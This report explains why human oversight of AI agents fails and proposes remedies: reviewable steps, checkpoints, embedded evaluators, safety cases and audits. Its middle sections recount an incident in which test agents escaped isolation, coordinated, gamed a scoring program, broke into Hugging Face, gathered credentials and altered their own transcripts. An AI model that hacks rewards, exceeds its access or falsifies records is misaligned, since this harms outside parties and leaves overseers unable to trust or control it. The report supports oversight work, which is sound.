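Companies often respond to worries about agents by saying that a person is in charge. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users they were "always in control", because the agent would ask permission before taking important actions and they could interrupt it.

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that human supervision of AI agents often fails because people get the power to intervene, such as a pause button, without the means to use it well. A supervisor also has to know what the agent is bad at, see what it is doing and have some control over how it works.

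A computational biology laboratory tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The answer fell within the accepted range, so the researchers noticed the fault only when they went back over the agent's steps.

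The laboratory's lead researcher described another fault that is even harder to see. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between the two programming languages can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

Reading everything an agent did is often impractical. In a system called Magentic-One, five agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log, to work out which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. Someone watching live must interpret the same material in less time. Passi and Singh add that a reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

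These cases show how supervision can fail, but not how often. The laboratory's researchers examined finished runs instead of watching agents live, so the cases are better evidence about reviewing work than about monitoring it.

Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want agents to show a few signs suited to the task instead of a full log. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a simple plot of both legs can reveal that an analysis has gone wrong.

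They advise organisations that use agents to arrange access to the logs beforehand, decide what counts as an incident, and name the people who can stop an agent or cancel its logins. Those people need time and training for the job, or they become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

### What people are still needed for

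Passi and Singh want to keep people involved and expect human oversight always to be necessary. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) argue for human oversight in regulated work, such as deciding on permits. They reason that an official who signs a decision can be held accountable for it, and can catch an error before it enters a record that is hard to correct.

Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where the agent always stops at a fixed step, from escalation, where it stops when it judges that it needs help. Escalation saves people's time, but it depends on a kind of self-assessment that agents do badly. A checkpoint before every payment still works when the agent is wrongly confident. They also suggest letting agents write drafts that only a person can make final, so that most mistakes stay easy to undo.

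A model isn't yet a good replacement for a human reviewer, since more than half of the patches that Kaddour and colleagues' model reviewers would have accepted were faulty. A person who checks a few important steps properly is probably more useful than one who approves hundreds of requests a day.

### Agents that were less contained than OpenAI believed

A developer can also make the opposite mistake to the illusion of autonomy, believing its agents are more contained or more dependent on people than they are. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

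METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up work. About 700 joined the attack. Together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone, so testing one agent at a time would have underestimated them.

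Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents looked for ways to fool the scoring program instead of stopping. Most had already found the right answer by cheating, but wrongly believed the program would check how they got it. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's version didn't make that check.

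OpenAI had several chances to notice. This timeline combines its own account with reports from Axios (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026) and Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board |
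| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an internal service to fail | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated, and the next day found that its own agents were responsible |

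OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors it had at the time might have done less well, since OpenAI has improved them with the benefit of hindsight.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would make it harder to repeat the decision of 27 June.

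In a later test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. A model's good behaviour in a product is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in the developer's own experiments.

Feng and colleagues suggested that level 5 agents, which work without a user, might be justifiable in a closed environment. OpenAI had tested its environment and believed it was closed, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. A plan to let agents rewrite themselves in isolation carries the same risk.

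The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Logs should therefore be stored where agents can't write to them, and investigators should compare them with records from other systems. METR's findings are limited because the transcripts were so long that its investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

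### Whether the agents had goals of their own

An essay in Social Europe argues that AI agents have not begun to act for themselves, though some people take incidents like this as a sign that they have. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and notes that these agents stuck to the tasks people had given them even when the tasks were impossible. It argues that real agents would have refused or tried to escape. A few declined to join the attack, some calling it unethical, but other copies of the same model took part. The essay attributes this to random variation and concludes that the people who set the goals and the conditions remain responsible.

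The conclusion about responsibility seems right whichever definition of agency one prefers. The claim about goals needs some qualification, because OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group. They also adopted one another's goals. Nobody had assigned these goals, though they grew out of the assigned tasks and so don't show that the agents had ends of their own. An overseer who knew only the instructions would not have expected an attack on another company.

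### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's investigation began after the damage. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, could find problems earlier.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model don't see how the company uses models before release or whether its monitors cover all of them. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has a stake in the argument, but the Hugging Face incident supports it. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack, so a test before release would not have included it.

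In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. By December both companies had started, but Anthropic appeared to have given outsiders more access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team has six members, with desks and company equipment. They can't see customer data or privileged legal correspondence, and generally can't see the models' architecture.

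Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can redact material in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can complain publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much. Redactions can still leave readers with little to check, as they did in METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI says the arrangement meets its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

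Financial ties can compromise evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

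METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that, while drafting its findings, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, but it stands by its conclusions.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. A CNBC story, reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

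### Safety cases and audits

Access is more useful if evaluators have specific claims to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to confirm or refute a developer's claims about safety. A safety case sets out such claims. Feng and colleagues describe it as an argument that a system is safe in a given setting, including the objectives the system must meet, the evidence that it meets them and the conditions under which the argument holds. OpenAI has proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues.

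A developer might claim that agents in its test environment can't reach the internet, and offer its security tests as evidence. OpenAI might have made this claim sincerely in June 2026, because it had tested its environment, but the claim would have been false. An embedded evaluator might have refuted it just by asking OpenAI's staff, without finding the flaw, because one team had seen agents online in late May.

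After an incident, evaluators also need to find out what caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. In OpenAI's case, training may well have contributed, since Axios reports that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken tools.

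The embedded evaluations are voluntary, while Illinois' SB 315 requires audits from 2028. An auditor of a self-modifying agent will have the same difficulty as a certifying body, because the version under review may be out of use within hours. The rules around the agent should change more slowly, so an auditor can check which parts of its own code the agent cannot edit, whether the company tested each version before using it, and who had the authority to stop the agent.
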